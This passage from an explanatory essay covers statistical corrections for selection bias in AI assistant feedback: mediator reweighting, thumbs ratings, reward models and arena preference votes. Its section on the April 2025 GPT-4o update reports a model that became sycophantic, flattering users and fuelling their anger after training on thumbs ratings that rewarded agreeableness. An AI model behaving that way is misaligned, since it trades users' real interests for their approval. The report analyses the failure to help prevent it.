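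For this form, Zhang and Lu require that, among users with the same L(a) and X, the version received be unrelated to both S(a) and Y(a). They conclude that the weights work only if the logs include every trait that affects both which version people choose and whether they rate, even though the other formula doesn't need those traits. This requirement seems stricter than necessary, because if the analyst averages the weighted ratings within each combination of A, L and X, the rating rates cancel and the result is exactly the other formula. The requirement does matter when the analyst uses a single rating rate for both versions.

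Simple averages within groups stop working when L combines many events, or is a continuous quantity such as time spent reading, because the groups become too small. *Constructing g-computation estimators* (Zivich and Lu, 2025) replaces them with a regression. The analyst fits a regression of Y on version and L among the responders, uses it to predict Y for everyone, including those who didn't respond, and averages the predictions for each version over the users who had it. The standard procedure averages them over all users, which repeats the mistake of post-stratification.

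Regression requires a correct model of the outcome, while weighting requires a correct model of who responds. Zivich and Lu prefer regression, partly because it generally gives narrower confidence intervals. In an A/B test with a yes-or-no L and plenty of ratings in each group, the analyst needs neither model, and the choice between the two approaches makes no difference.

### How the correction performs in simulations

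In a simulation, the researchers choose the true effect, so they can measure each method's error exactly. Breskin and colleagues simulated their vaccine trial with a million people. Zivich and Lu ran a modified version of it 5,000 times with 1,000 people each time. Zhang and Lu simulated both their malaria drug and their vaccine, generating 10,000 datasets for each at each of three sample sizes, from 100 to 10,000 people.

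The table shows errors in percentage points. Zhang and Lu did not test the common-weight method, but its errors follow from their simulation settings.

| Simulation | Responders only | Common weights | Separate weights for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breskin and colleagues, vaccine and injection pain | −4 | −6 | 0 |
| Zivich and Lu, modified vaccine trial | −2.8 | −14.4 | −0.1 |
| Zhang and Lu, malaria drug and fever | −12 | −16 | 0 |
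| Zhang and Lu, vaccine and infection | +12 | +25 | 0 |

Common weights did worse than no correction in all four cases, as in the finished-task example. This is a good reason not to add a post-treatment factor to an ordinary post-stratification just in case it helps, though common weights won't always do worse.

The errors also affect confidence intervals. In Zivich and Lu's trials, the 95% interval contained the true effect 87% of the time with responders only, 2% with common weights and 95% with separate weights. Larger samples make a biased method's coverage worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong number. In the malaria simulation, the drug does nothing, but with large enough samples the responders-only analysis found an effect every time. In the vaccine simulation, the responders-only analysis tended to miss a real benefit. The weighted analysis detected that benefit more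 often with 1,000 people than the responders-only analysis did with 10,000.

Zhang and Lu designed their simulations to satisfy the conditions of their theorems, so the results confirm that the mathematics works without testing whether the conditions are realistic. They acknowledge that the separation condition may be too strong in practice and leave the effect of violating it to future research.

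### When dissatisfied users rate more often

A violation can easily be large enough to reverse the result. Suppose that among users of the new version with the same L, dissatisfied users are three times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, perhaps because the new version apologises when it detects irritation and invites the user to report the problem. Rating behaviour for the old version is unchanged.

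Among users with finished tasks, 85% are satisfied, but because dissatisfied users are three times as likely to rate, satisfied users give only 0.85 / (0.85 + 3 × 0.15), or about 65%, of the ratings. Among users with unfinished tasks, 20% are satisfied, and they give 0.20 / (0.20 + 3 × 0.80), or about 8%, of the ratings. Mediator reweighting then gives 0.80 × 0.654 + 0.20 × 0.077 = 0.54 for the new version. The old version still gets 0.60, so a true gain of 12 points appears as a loss of 6. The estimated gain would disappear even if dissatisfied users were only about 2.2 times as likely to rate.

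If dissatisfied users of both versions were three times as likely to rate, the corrected figures would be 44% for the old version and 54% for the new. Both are far too low, but with these numbers the 10-point gain is close to the true gain of 12 points.

A rise in the share of users who leave ratings may be a sign of this problem. If satisfied users of the new version still rate 2% of finished tasks and 10% of unfinished ones, the extra complaints raise the overall rates to 2.6% and 26%. But a harmless reminder to all users could also raise the rates, and unchanged rates would not rule the problem out.

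*Towards a holistic understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (2026) gives a general theorem about this kind of ambiguity for cases where the analyst has outcomes for a selected sample and unbiased data on everyone's pre-treatment covariates. The analyst can recover the effect if and only if no two explanations they consider possible fit all the data equally well but imply different effects. Finished-task logs don't meet this condition if the analyst considers it possible that dissatisfied users are three times as likely to rate, because the new version's true figure would then be 72%, not the corrected 54%.

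### Harmless and harmful hidden causes

In the finished-task example, difficulty affects both L and Y, and nobody logs it. Mediator reweighting still gives the right answer because it uses only how satisfied users with each value of L are, for whatever reason, and not the effect of L on Y. Under the new version, satisfaction with unfinished tasks is 20% partly because all those tasks are hard. Reweighting applies that 20% to the silent users with unfinished tasks, whose tasks are just as hard.

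A hidden cause of both S and Y does cause bias, because it makes the raters different from other users with the same L. Suppose half of the new version's users with unfinished tasks are patient and half are impatient. Of the patient users, 35% are satisfied and 5% leave a rating. Of the impatient users, 5% are satisfied and 15% leave a rating. Overall, 20% are satisfied and 10% leave a rating, as before, but only 12.5% of the raters are satisfied. Collecting more ratings in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this bias.

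Two hidden causes can also violate the separation condition together when neither would alone. Suppose task difficulty affects both L, here whether the task gets finished, and satisfaction Y, while persistence affects both L and whether the user rates. If a persistent user's task is still unfinished, it was probably a hard one. Among users with unfinished tasks, the persistent ones therefore tend to have harder tasks and lower satisfaction, and they also differ from the others in how likely they are to rate. The separation condition fails even though persistence has no direct effect on satisfaction. Before relying on L, the analyst should ask what else affects it and whether any of those causes also affect rating.

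### What the company has to log

The shares P(L=l | A=a) cover all users of a version, so the company has to know L for those who didn't rate. If it knows L only for raters, it can only use the shares among raters, 17% of whom had finished tasks with the old version and 44% with the new. Weighting by those shares gives the raw ratings of 40% and 49%.

This rules out any L that comes from the feedback form, such as a question about whether the task is finished. A classifier that labels each conversation by whether the assistant finished the task has to run on unrated conversations too, and it has to work equally well on both versions. If it counted the new version's confident tone as success, it would overestimate that version's share of finished tasks.

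Mediator reweighting also requires separate shares for each version. A company cannot use the method if it knows only that its assistant finishes 65% of tasks overall, or if it has completion figures for the old version but not yet for the new one.

L should also come before the rating. If pressing thumbs-down opens an offer to try again, some retries result from the rating and do little to explain why the user rated. The company can avoid this by counting only retries before the button press and ending the count for unrated conversations at a comparable point.

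### Why this is not mediation analysis

Statisticians use similar-looking weights to study how an effect arises. Linden (2026), in *Ratio-of-mediator-probability weighting for causal mediation analysis*, reviews a method that splits an effect into an indirect part, which runs through a chosen mediator, and a direct part, which covers everything else. The similar names are easy to confuse, but this method estimates a different quantity and needs stronger assumptions.

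In the finished-task example, the analyst would estimate how satisfied users of the new version would be if it finished only as many tasks as the old one. Each user with a finished task gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625, and each user with an unfinished task gets 0.50 / 0.20 = 2.5. The estimated satisfaction is 0.50 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.525. The new version would then seem to gain 19.5 points by finishing more tasks (from 0.525 to 0.72) and to lose 7.5 points for other reasons (from 0.60 to 0.525).

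The hidden differences in difficulty can make that split badly wrong. Suppose the new version pleases users with medium tasks only because it finishes those tasks. Then the direct effect is zero, and all 12 points come from finishing more tasks. The apparent loss of 7.5 points arises because the weights use people with hard tasks to represent how people with medium tasks would have felt if the new version had failed them.

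Linden therefore requires the analyst to account for every common cause of the mediator and the outcome, even in a randomised experiment, because the mediator is not randomised. The method also generally fails if the treatment affects such a common cause. In *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias*, Khan, Sequeira and colleagues (2025) extend mediation analysis to selected samples. They study how a patient's socioeconomic position affects the chance of joining the waiting list for a liver transplant, when only some of the referred patients complete the evaluation.

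Khan and colleagues explain that mediation analysis often relies on a "cross-world" assumption. In the finished-task example, this assumption would relate users' satisfaction with the new version to whether the old version would have finished their task. No experiment can show both for the same user at the same time. Mediator reweighting doesn't need this assumption because it always pairs the outcome under one version with L under that same version. A company can therefore estimate how much better the new version is overall even if it cannot tell how much of the gain comes from finishing more tasks.

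## Correcting thumbs ratings left by a small share of users

Mediator reweighting works when logged events explain who leaves a rating. Thumbs ratings are a hard case because very few users leave them, and their main reason for doing so may be how they feel about the answer, which the logs record only indirectly. The bias that remains after weighting depends on how much more likely annoyed users are to rate than satisfied ones, and we can't determine this by counting ratings.

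### How many people rate, and which ones

Nam and colleagues studied Google developers who left about 200 ratings in roughly 120 of 6,300 conversations, so only 2% of conversations had any rating. Rated conversations averaged nearly two ratings each, so the 200 ratings amount to fewer than 200 independent opinions. Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, put production response rates at 0.5% to 5% and write that some topics draw 10 to 30 times as many ratings per conversation as others. Their source is an earlier disclosure by Gupta and Morandi about a deployment where estimated quality was 34% from the raw ratings and 83% after correction.

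These figures show how many people rate, but not whether unhappy users rate more often than happy ones. Morandi and Viswanathan assume they do, and users' follow-up messages seem consistent with that. *WildFeedback* (2024) describes a search for signs of satisfaction ("thank you") and dissatisfaction ("revise it") in 148,715 multi-turn conversations from the public WildChat collection. The search found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447, together about 12.8% of the total. GPT-4 derived the search criteria from conversations with thumbs ratings, so they may work less well for users who don't leave ratings.

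A ratio of 2.5 complaints to every thank-you doesn't prove that unhappy users speak up more. The ratio would be about 2.5 if the assistants served only 29% of users well and happy and unhappy users were equally likely to speak up, or if they served 80% well and unhappy users were ten times as likely to speak up. Thumbs ratings also depend on both how many users were served well and how likely each group is to leave a rating.

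### From raw ratings to a weighted estimate

The analyst first chooses which factors to weight on. A useful factor predicts both whether users leave a rating and how well the assistant served them, and it is logged for every conversation. Topic can be determined from the first prompt alone. For answer length, refusals, retries and the tone of the user's next message, the analyst needs to calculate the share of conversations in each category separately for each model version. Follow-up messages are especially useful because they are the most direct sign of annoyance in the logs. A user who writes "still wrong" is probably unhappy whether or not they leave a rating.

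In this invented example, one version of an assistant has 10,000 conversations on a single topic, and the analyst sorts them by whether the user complains in their next message.

| Next message | Conversations | Well served | Ratings | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 180 | 20 (11%) |
| No complaint | 8,000 | 6,400 (80%) | 96 | 64 (67%) |

Next, the analyst estimates the chance that a conversation gets a rating. It is 9% after a complaint and 1.2% otherwise, so each rating stands for about 11 conversations in the complaint group and about 83 in the other. The raw ratings give a quality of 30%. Weighting each rating by the number of conversations it stands for gives 0.2 × 0.11 + 0.8 × 0.67, or 56%. The true figure, which the analyst can't see, is 68%.

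Weighting has removed most of the error, but the estimate is still 12 points too low because the complaints don't capture all of the users' annoyance. Badly served users rate twice as often as well-served ones, both after a complaint (10% against 5%) and otherwise (2% against 1%), so the separation condition fails.

Because the 96 ratings without a complaint carry most of the weight, the 276 ratings give an estimate only about as precise as 145 equally weighted ratings would. The 95% interval is 56% plus or minus roughly 8 points, which excludes the true value.

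If there are more than a few factors, the analyst can fit a regression on all conversations that predicts whether each one gets a rating, allowing the prediction to differ by version. The model is easy to check because, after weighting, the rated conversations should match the full logs in topic mix, answer length and number of retries. A good match means the response rates are right for the logged factors, but annoyance may still affect which conversations get rated among those that look the same in the logs.

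A partial check for that is to add finer factors and see whether the estimate moves. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend splitting topics further, because if the estimate changes, the coarser groups probably hid differences between raters and everyone else. In the example above, adding complaints moved the estimate by 26 points, and an analyst should suspect that a better measure of annoyance would move it again. A stable estimate can still be biased, because splitting topics has no effect if annoyed users are twice as likely to rate in every topic.

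### Weighting by topic, tested against known answers

To test a correction, researchers need conversations whose quality they already know. Morandi and Viswanathan used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored four model answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. They sampled 5,000 prompts, with 20,000 answers, and counted an answer as good if it scored at least 7 out of 10, which 62.5% did. GPT-4's scores have known biases, such as towards particular answer lengths, so the test can show whether a correction recovers GPT-4's verdict but not whether people would agree with that verdict.

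They then used software to group the prompts into 18 topics by clustering similar text, and dropped the roughly 49% of answers whose prompts fitted no cluster. That is tolerable in an experiment, but a company that did the same would be estimating quality only on common topics, and its assistant may well handle unusual requests worst.

Next they simulated the raters. In each topic, satisfied users had a fixed chance of rating, between 2% and 12%. For dissatisfied users, they multiplied that chance by a factor between 1 and a chosen maximum, which was 10 in the main test. Everyone who rated did so honestly. About 17% of answers received a rating, far more than the Google assistant's 0.6%. At that lower rate, the same answers would have yielded about 60 ratings, or three or four per topic.

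The basic version of the method estimates each topic's response rate and its share of thumbs-up ratings, both with a hierarchical Bayesian model. The model pulls estimates for topics with few ratings towards the average of all topics, so a topic with only three ratings, all thumbs-down, doesn't get an estimated share of zero. The method then averages the thumbs-up shares, weighting each topic by its number of conversations, which is post-stratification by topic with some smoothing.

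The researchers compared it with ordinary inverse probability weighting and with four variants that let satisfied and dissatisfied users rate at different rates.

| Method | Assumption about rating rates | Estimate (truth 62.5%) | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | Ratings represent everyone | 26% | 36 |
| Inverse probability weighting by topic | Same for satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic | 38% | 25 |
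| Basic | Same for satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic | 36% | 26 |
| Corrected-Global | Two rates, one overall quality, no topics | 37% | 25 |
| Enhanced | Two rates, identical in every topic | 85% | 22 |
| Hierarchical-Sentiment | Two rates per topic, almost no prior knowledge of them | 30% | 32 |
| Hierarchical-Informed | Two rates per topic, with prior knowledge of both | 55% | 8 |

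Weighting by topic corrects for topics that attract a lot of ratings, but here it removes only about 10 of the 36 points of error, because dissatisfied users are still overrepresented within each topic. The Enhanced method allows for this but assumes that the rating rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users are the same in every topic. It overcorrects badly, and its 95% interval of 83% to 86% doesn't reflect that error.

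Hierarchical-Informed comes close because the researchers gave it approximate information about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings. They supplied this as two priors, which describe what is plausible before seeing the data. One centres satisfied users' chance of rating on 7%. The other centres the ratio of dissatisfied users' chance to satisfied users' chance on 2.5. The model has no comparable information about quality.

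Its advantage depends on how strongly dissatisfaction drives ratings. The errors below are in percentage points.

| Maximum ratio of rating rates | Raw average | Weighting by topic | Basic | Hierarchical-Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18 | 12 | 13 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36 | 25 | 26 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43 | 31 | 33 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the raw error as 25 to 43 points across this range, but the detailed results run from 2.5 to 43. The abstract's error of 22 to 33 points for models without the priors holds for a maximum ratio of 10. When only topic affects who rates, simple weighting is almost exact, and Hierarchical-Informed has the largest error of any method tested because its priors build in a difference that doesn't exist.

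The researchers also repeated the main test 50 times with new simulated raters. The 95% interval from Hierarchical-Informed contained the true quality every time, while Basic's never did. But the Hierarchical-Informed interval was typically 40 points wide. An interval that wide can show that the raw figure of 26% is probably wrong, but not which of two versions is better when they differ by five points.

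### Why the same ratings fit different levels of quality

Morandi and Viswanathan explain the failures with a counting argument. Each topic yields two useful numbers, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, but there are three unknowns: the quality q, the rating rate of satisfied users r₊ and the rating rate of dissatisfied users r₋. If the topic has n conversations, the expected counts are

thumbs-up = n × q × r₊

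thumbs-down = n × (1 − q) × r₋

Two equations can't determine three unknowns. Statisticians say that quality is not identified, which means that even unlimited data of this kind would leave it open. Take a topic with 10,000 conversations, 160 thumbs-up and 240 thumbs-down. All of these explanations fit perfectly:

| Quality | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Ratio of rates |
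|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 3% | 0.4 |
| 40% | 4% | 4% | 1 |
| 60% | 2.7% | 6% | 2.25 |
| 80% | 2% | 12% | 6 |

Dividing one equation by the other gives a formula that an analyst can use on any dashboard:

q / (1 − q) = (thumbs-up / thumbs-down) × (r₋ / r₊)

The odds of good service are the odds of a thumbs-up times the ratio of the two rating rates. Weighting by topic sets that ratio to 1 within each topic. Any other correction needs a source for the ratio. Hierarchical-Informed takes it from the prior, so the prior determines the correction, as the paper acknowledges. Morandi and Viswanathan reply that the prior concerns only how people use the buttons and does not constrain quality. That is true of the model's form, but once the counts are known, the ratio determines quality. In the topic above, a ratio of 2.5 means a quality of 62.5%.

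The two default priors can also contradict each other. For the same topic, a 7% rating rate among satisfied users implies a quality of 23%. On a product like the Google assistant, where users rate only 0.6% of turns, a 7% rate would imply a quality below 9% even if every rating were a thumbs-up. The researchers chose the 7% default by calibrating on their simulation, where it equals the average rate they had built in, so the test shows how the method performs when the prior is about right.

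For a new product, they advise estimating the rating rates from the dashboard. The company assumes that quality is about 50%, doubles its thumbs-up rate to get r₊, and uses the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up as the ratio of rating rates. If 5% of conversations get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down, r₊ is 10% and the ratio is 2. Putting these values back into the equations gives a quality of exactly 50%, as it would for any dashboard, because the company assumed 50%. The corrected overall figure will therefore start near 50% however good or bad the assistant is.

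Morandi and Viswanathan argue that the assumption is harmless because quality between 30% and 70% implies similar rates. In the dashboard example, however, that range corresponds to ratios from 0.9 to 4.7, which is wider than the central band of the prior (1.4 to 4.6). They also call 30% to 70% wider than is reasonable for a commercial product, but the deployment they cite as motivation had a corrected quality of 83%. If topic played no part in that case, raising the estimate from 34% to 83% would take a ratio of about 9.5, while the default of 2.5 would have given 56%.

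A prior is more useful when it comes from somewhere else, such as a sample of conversations that reviewers have graded for quality. The company could then keep the same rates for later versions, as the paper suggests, and treat changes in the counts as changes in quality. That works only if the new version doesn't alter how people rate. Morandi and Viswanathan say the priors carry over as long as the buttons stay the same, but the rates can still change if the assistant starts asking "Did this help?"

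The paper's stated assumptions are also in tension. It starts from the premise that dissatisfied users are more likely to rate, but its identifying condition is that, within a topic, whether a user rates is unrelated to the quality of the answer. Both could hold if the topics with the worst answers happened to attract the most ratings. But the condition fails in the paper's own example of people resetting passwords, where frustrated users rate more readily, and in the simulation whenever the ratio exceeds 1. The successful model instead assumes that, once topic and quality are fixed, no other hidden factor affects who rates. That is easier to believe, but the model requires someone to supply the ratio.

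An analyst also can't pick the right model by checking which one best predicts the ratings. On a standard test of prediction, Basic and Hierarchical-Informed scored almost the same, though one missed the true quality by 26 points and the other by 8. Morandi and Viswanathan conclude that analysts should compare corrections on simulated data with a known answer. That is sensible as long as the simulation doesn't share its assumptions with the favoured method.

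### Training on weighted ratings

Developers use thumbs ratings both to train reward models and to measure quality, and a biased set of ratings distorts both. The standard remedy comes from recommender systems, which predict how someone would rate a film or product they haven't rated. Morandi and Viswanathan trace it to work by Marlin and Zemel in 2009 and to *Recommendations as Treatments*, a 2016 paper by Schnabel and colleagues. In that field, low ratings are more likely to be missing, presumably because people avoid films they expect to dislike. With thumbs buttons, the usual suspicion is that positive ratings are more likely to be missing.

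*Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to estimate a model's average prediction error when most ratings are missing. Imputation fills in a guessed error for each missing rating. Inverse probability weighting divides each observed error by the estimated chance that the case was rated. The doubly robust method starts from the guessed errors and uses the weighted ratings to correct them, so it is right if either the guesses or the estimated chances are right. All three methods normally use models fitted to logged features and rated cases. If raters differ from silent users with the same features, the guesses and the chances can both be wrong, and the doubly robust estimate can then be wrong too.

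Li and colleagues add a correction for ratings that don't match what people think. Let d be the chance that a well-served rater presses thumbs-down, and u the chance that a badly served rater presses thumbs-up. Training works by minimising a loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. Write ℓ₁ for the penalty if the user was really well served and ℓ₀ if not. The corrected penalties are

for a thumbs-up: [(1 − u) × ℓ₁ − d × ℓ₀] / (1 − d − u)

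for a thumbs-down: [(1 − d) × ℓ₀ − u × ℓ₁] / (1 − d − u)

Suppose that 5% of ratings on truly positive cases are mistaken thumbs-downs (d) and 20% of ratings on truly negative cases are mistaken thumbs-ups (u). If ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the penalties when the true answer is positive and negative, a thumbs-up counts as 1.07ℓ₁ − 0.07ℓ₀ and a thumbs-down as 1.27ℓ₀ − 0.27ℓ₁. Averaged over the mistakes, these corrected penalties equal the penalty for the true answer. Each is then divided by the chance that the case is rated. To find d and u, Li and colleagues assume that at least one case is certain to be positive and at least one certain to be negative, so the highest predicted thumbs-up rate equals 1 − d and the lowest equals u. This method relies on the extremes of a fitted model, where predictions are usually least reliable.

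*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies both ideas to reward models trained on clicks, copies and upvotes. It weights each training example by the inverse of the probability that a user gives feedback on that answer, and it uses a loss that allows for mistaken labels. The paper shares three authors with the recommender study. Its weights require the separation condition, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own description of people responding to answers they feel strongly about.

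On three public datasets, CausalRM's reward models had average errors of 0.27 (HelpSteer), 0.225 (UltraFeedback) and 0.119 (PKU-SafeRLHF). Wang, Pan and colleagues also report large practical gains on two safety tests for language models trained with the corrected rewards, 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. But these tests measure how well a model handles harmful requests, so high scores don't establish that the weights recovered the opinions of users who left no rating.

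Weighting can make a reward model less accurate. In a closely related study, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated a product where users copy some of the answers they like and never register dislike. The usual weighting methods treated every uncopied answer as bad. On HelpSteer, a reward model trained with inverse probability weights explained 5.5% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 11.8% for one trained without correction. On UltraFeedback the two were about equal, and on PKU-SafeRLHF weighting helped a little.

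Their own method, ImplicitRM, estimates how likely each uncopied answer is to have pleased its user, and it explained 31.1% on HelpSteer. But it has the same counting problem, because a 10% copy rate for some kind of answer could mean that users like half of the answers and copy a fifth of the ones they like, or that they like a fifth and copy half of those. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that it has already estimated these probabilities correctly. ImplicitRM also builds on an existing reward model, which may supply some of the missing information about quality.

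Error rates are just as hard to learn from ratings alone. People mostly agree when judging a reply that ignores an instruction, but they disagree over whether practical help or sympathy is better, so one d and one u won't fit every answer. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CleanRM* that noisy feedback generally can't identify error rates that vary in this way. They estimate the rates from 5% of the training data, which they set aside with trusted labels. With simulated errors on HelpSteer, the resulting reward model explained 34% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 10% for a version with a single error rate for all answers. An uncorrected model did worse than always predicting the average.

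### The GPT-4o update and ratings that reward agreeableness

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after finishing the rollout. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and fresher data. The company believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

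This is a different problem from an unrepresentative set of raters. Suppose everyone rates both versions. The old version serves 70% of people well, and all of its ratings are accurate, so it gets 70% thumbs-up. The new version serves only 60% well, but it is so agreeable that half of the badly served users press thumbs-up anyway, which brings it to 80%. Because everyone rates, every weight is 1, and re-weighting leaves the worse version 10 points ahead. In the terms used for label errors, u has risen from zero to 50% for the new version only, so a correction that uses the same u for both versions would miss the change.

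Ratings can come from an unrepresentative group and also reward flattery, and weighting addresses only the first problem. If contented users seldom rate and tend to approve of whatever agrees with them, giving their few ratings more weight makes the result more representative of what users would click, but possibly less accurate about whether the model helped them.

OpenAI's account does not establish how much selection contributed to the failure, because it gives no response rates and does not compare raters with other users. The positive A/B test does not establish this either, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

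A developer could distinguish misleading ratings from unrepresentative raters by having trained reviewers grade a sample of rated and unrated conversations without seeing the ratings. If users gave a thumbs-up to many conversations that the reviewers marked as poor, the ratings are misleading. If the reviewers graded rated conversations much lower than unrated ones from the same model version, the raters are unrepresentative.

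## Preference votes between two answers, and the reward models trained on them

A habit of complaining, or of approving of everything, can skew a user's thumbs ratings, but it doesn't by itself favour either answer in a side-by-side vote, because the user compares two answers to the same prompt. Users still choose whether to vote, though, usually after seeing the answers. Mediator reweighting can correct for that when a logged reaction, such as how long the user read, explains who votes, but not when people vote because of which answer they prefer or how strongly. No published study seems to have tested the method on preference votes, so this conclusion is based on the conditions of Zhang and Lu's theorem.

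### The Bradley-Terry model

Most leaderboards and reward models turn votes into scores with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each competitor i has a score sᵢ, and its chance of beating competitor j depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 0.5 means 62% and a gap of 1 means 73%. The gap is the log-odds of winning: divide the chance of winning by the chance of losing, then take the natural logarithm. Gaps add up, so if i leads j by 0.5 and j leads k by 0.5, i must lead k by 1.

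The public voting site Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by a rescaled Bradley-Terry score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that this score requires a chain of match-ups linking every model to every other. A reward model scores individual answers to a prompt instead of whole models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the statistical theory for arenas doesn't carry over directly, because a single network has to score every possible prompt and answer. An arena needs only one score per model, and most models have thousands of votes, while a reward model has to score answers that nobody has voted on.

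### The win rate and the reward function

Suppose the company from the earlier examples now shows some users an answer from each version of its assistant. The treatment, A, is the comparison the user sees. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the user prefers the new version's answer and 0 if they prefer the old one's. Selection, S, is 1 if the user votes. A post-treatment factor, L, is any reaction to the two answers before the vote, such as reading time or scrolling to the end.

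The company may want to estimate either of two things from the votes. The *win rate* is the share of all comparisons in which the user prefers the new version, averaged over users, the prompts they write and the answers they get. It helps the company decide whether to release the new version. The *reward function* scores every answer to every prompt, and the company needs it to train the next model. The company has to specify which one it wants to estimate, because selective voting can bias the win rate without biasing the reward function.

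### When only the prompt and the answers affect who votes

Suppose 60% of comparisons are about code, where users prefer the new version 65% of the time, and 40% are about writing, where they prefer it 45% of the time. The true win rate is 57%. If 2% of users with coding questions vote and 6% of users with writing questions do, the raw win rate is 52%. Post-stratifying by prompt type brings it back to 57%.

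The votes on each type of prompt were right all along, at 65% and 45%. The same is true of any single pair of answers when nothing but the prompt and the answers affects the chance of a vote:

P(Y=1 | pair, S=1) = P(Y=1 | pair)

If a reward model is flexible enough to fit every pair, re-weighting the votes is unnecessary and would only make the model noisier. The training data must still include some votes on every kind of pair.

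*Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that Arena deliberately shows people more match-ups between models of similar strength, because those need the most votes to settle. This doesn't distort the result of any one match-up, but it does change any average taken over all the votes.

Weights matter again when the reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences. Suppose detailed answers beat brief ones with log-odds of +1 on coding questions and −1 in small talk, but the reward model must give detail the same bonus everywhere. If half the votes concern code, the best-fitting bonus is zero. If three-quarters do, it is 0.47, and training on that reward will make the assistant long-winded in small talk. If actual use is split evenly, re-weighting the votes to match it brings the bonus back to zero, which is the best compromise but still wrong for both kinds of prompt. *Nash Learning from Human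 Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that whenever no Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting one depends on which answers the developer sampled.

Real votes depart from Bradley-Terry. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that when two models are near-copies, the stronger one wins more often than their scores imply. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, although their results against shared opponents imply 60.3%. Between two versions of one model, the log-odds of a win were 1.37 times what the scores predict, or 1.21 times if ties count. A company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one should therefore count direct votes between the two rather than rely on a leaderboard. Bakshi and colleagues only hypothesise that reward models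 have the same problem, because Arena scores a model across many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer at a time.

*Patterning in Practice*, a 2026 paper on reward models, shows how much weighting the training data can affect a model. The method calculates a weight for each training pair so that the retrained model relies less on surface cues. The weights are meant to change what the model learns from a given set of votes, regardless of who cast them.

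*Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (Chen, Fuh and Tsai, 2026) applies inverse probability weights to comparisons. It estimates how likely a shopper is to come across each item, multiplies the two chances to get the chance of observing a pair, and weights each comparison by the inverse of that chance. This corrects for exposure if the items' features explain it. In the paper's application to an online wine shop, though, a comparison enters the data when a customer has bought one kind of wine and not another, which depends on taste as well as exposure. Weights based only on the wines can't separate the two.

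### When a logged reaction affects who votes

Suppose half of the users read both answers and half skim them, and that readers and skimmers differ in what they prefer and how often they vote.

| Users | Comparisons | Prefer new answer | Votes | Votes for new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 5,000 | 40% | 400 (8%) | 160 |
| Skimmers | 5,000 | 70% | 100 (2%) | 70 |

The new version gets 230 of the 500 votes, or 46%. Weighting readers and skimmers by their shares of all comparisons gives 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 55%. The correction changes the winner, and a reward model trained on the raw votes would wrongly learn to prefer the old version.

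The separation condition has to hold both among readers and among skimmers, and the company has to log reading behaviour even for people who ignored the request to vote. Reading time is harder to compare between voters and non-voters because voting may cut it short. It is easier to compare whether users scrolled to the end of both answers within, say, the first 30 seconds, provided the company excludes votes cast before then or handles them separately.

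With only one comparison, the common and separate shares of L are the same, so the error that made an improvement look like a loss can't occur, but it can with several match-ups. Suppose 80% of users skim when two long-winded models are compared and 20% skim when two concise ones are, with the same preferences as before. The true win rates of the new models are 64% and 46%. If the two match-ups are equally common, an analyst who uses the pooled share of skimmers, 50%, gets 55% for both. An arena therefore needs separate shares for each pair of models.

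### Whether skimmers' verdicts should count

The corrected 55% is the share of users who prefer the new answer when they read as they normally do. A company can reasonably use it to learn which version its users will like, but it is a poor measure of accuracy because users who skim may prefer a thorough-looking answer that contains a serious mistake.

Votes from compar:IA, a public arena run by the French government, may hint at what skimmers respond to. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 127,092 of these votes and found that one standard deviation more bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, and more varied vocabulary with 16.8% higher odds. Voters can see bold text at a glance but have to read to notice vocabulary. In conversations with several turns, the association with bold text was much weaker, while the one with vocabulary hardly changed.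 People who stay longer may read more closely, but they also chose to stay, and Zilinskas and colleagues treat the difference as descriptive.

An arena's operators can also exclude hasty votes. *CoArena* (2026), which describes an arena for AI agents that operate computers, removes votes cast faster than anyone could have read the two results and reports how many it removed. In the example, removing the skimmers' votes leaves 40%.

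That figure describes the people who read the answers. It would describe everyone's considered preference only if skimmers would agree with readers after reading the answers themselves. They may not, since people tend to skim some kinds of answer and study others. Mediator reweighting avoids this assumption because it doesn't estimate how skimmers would vote if they read the answers.

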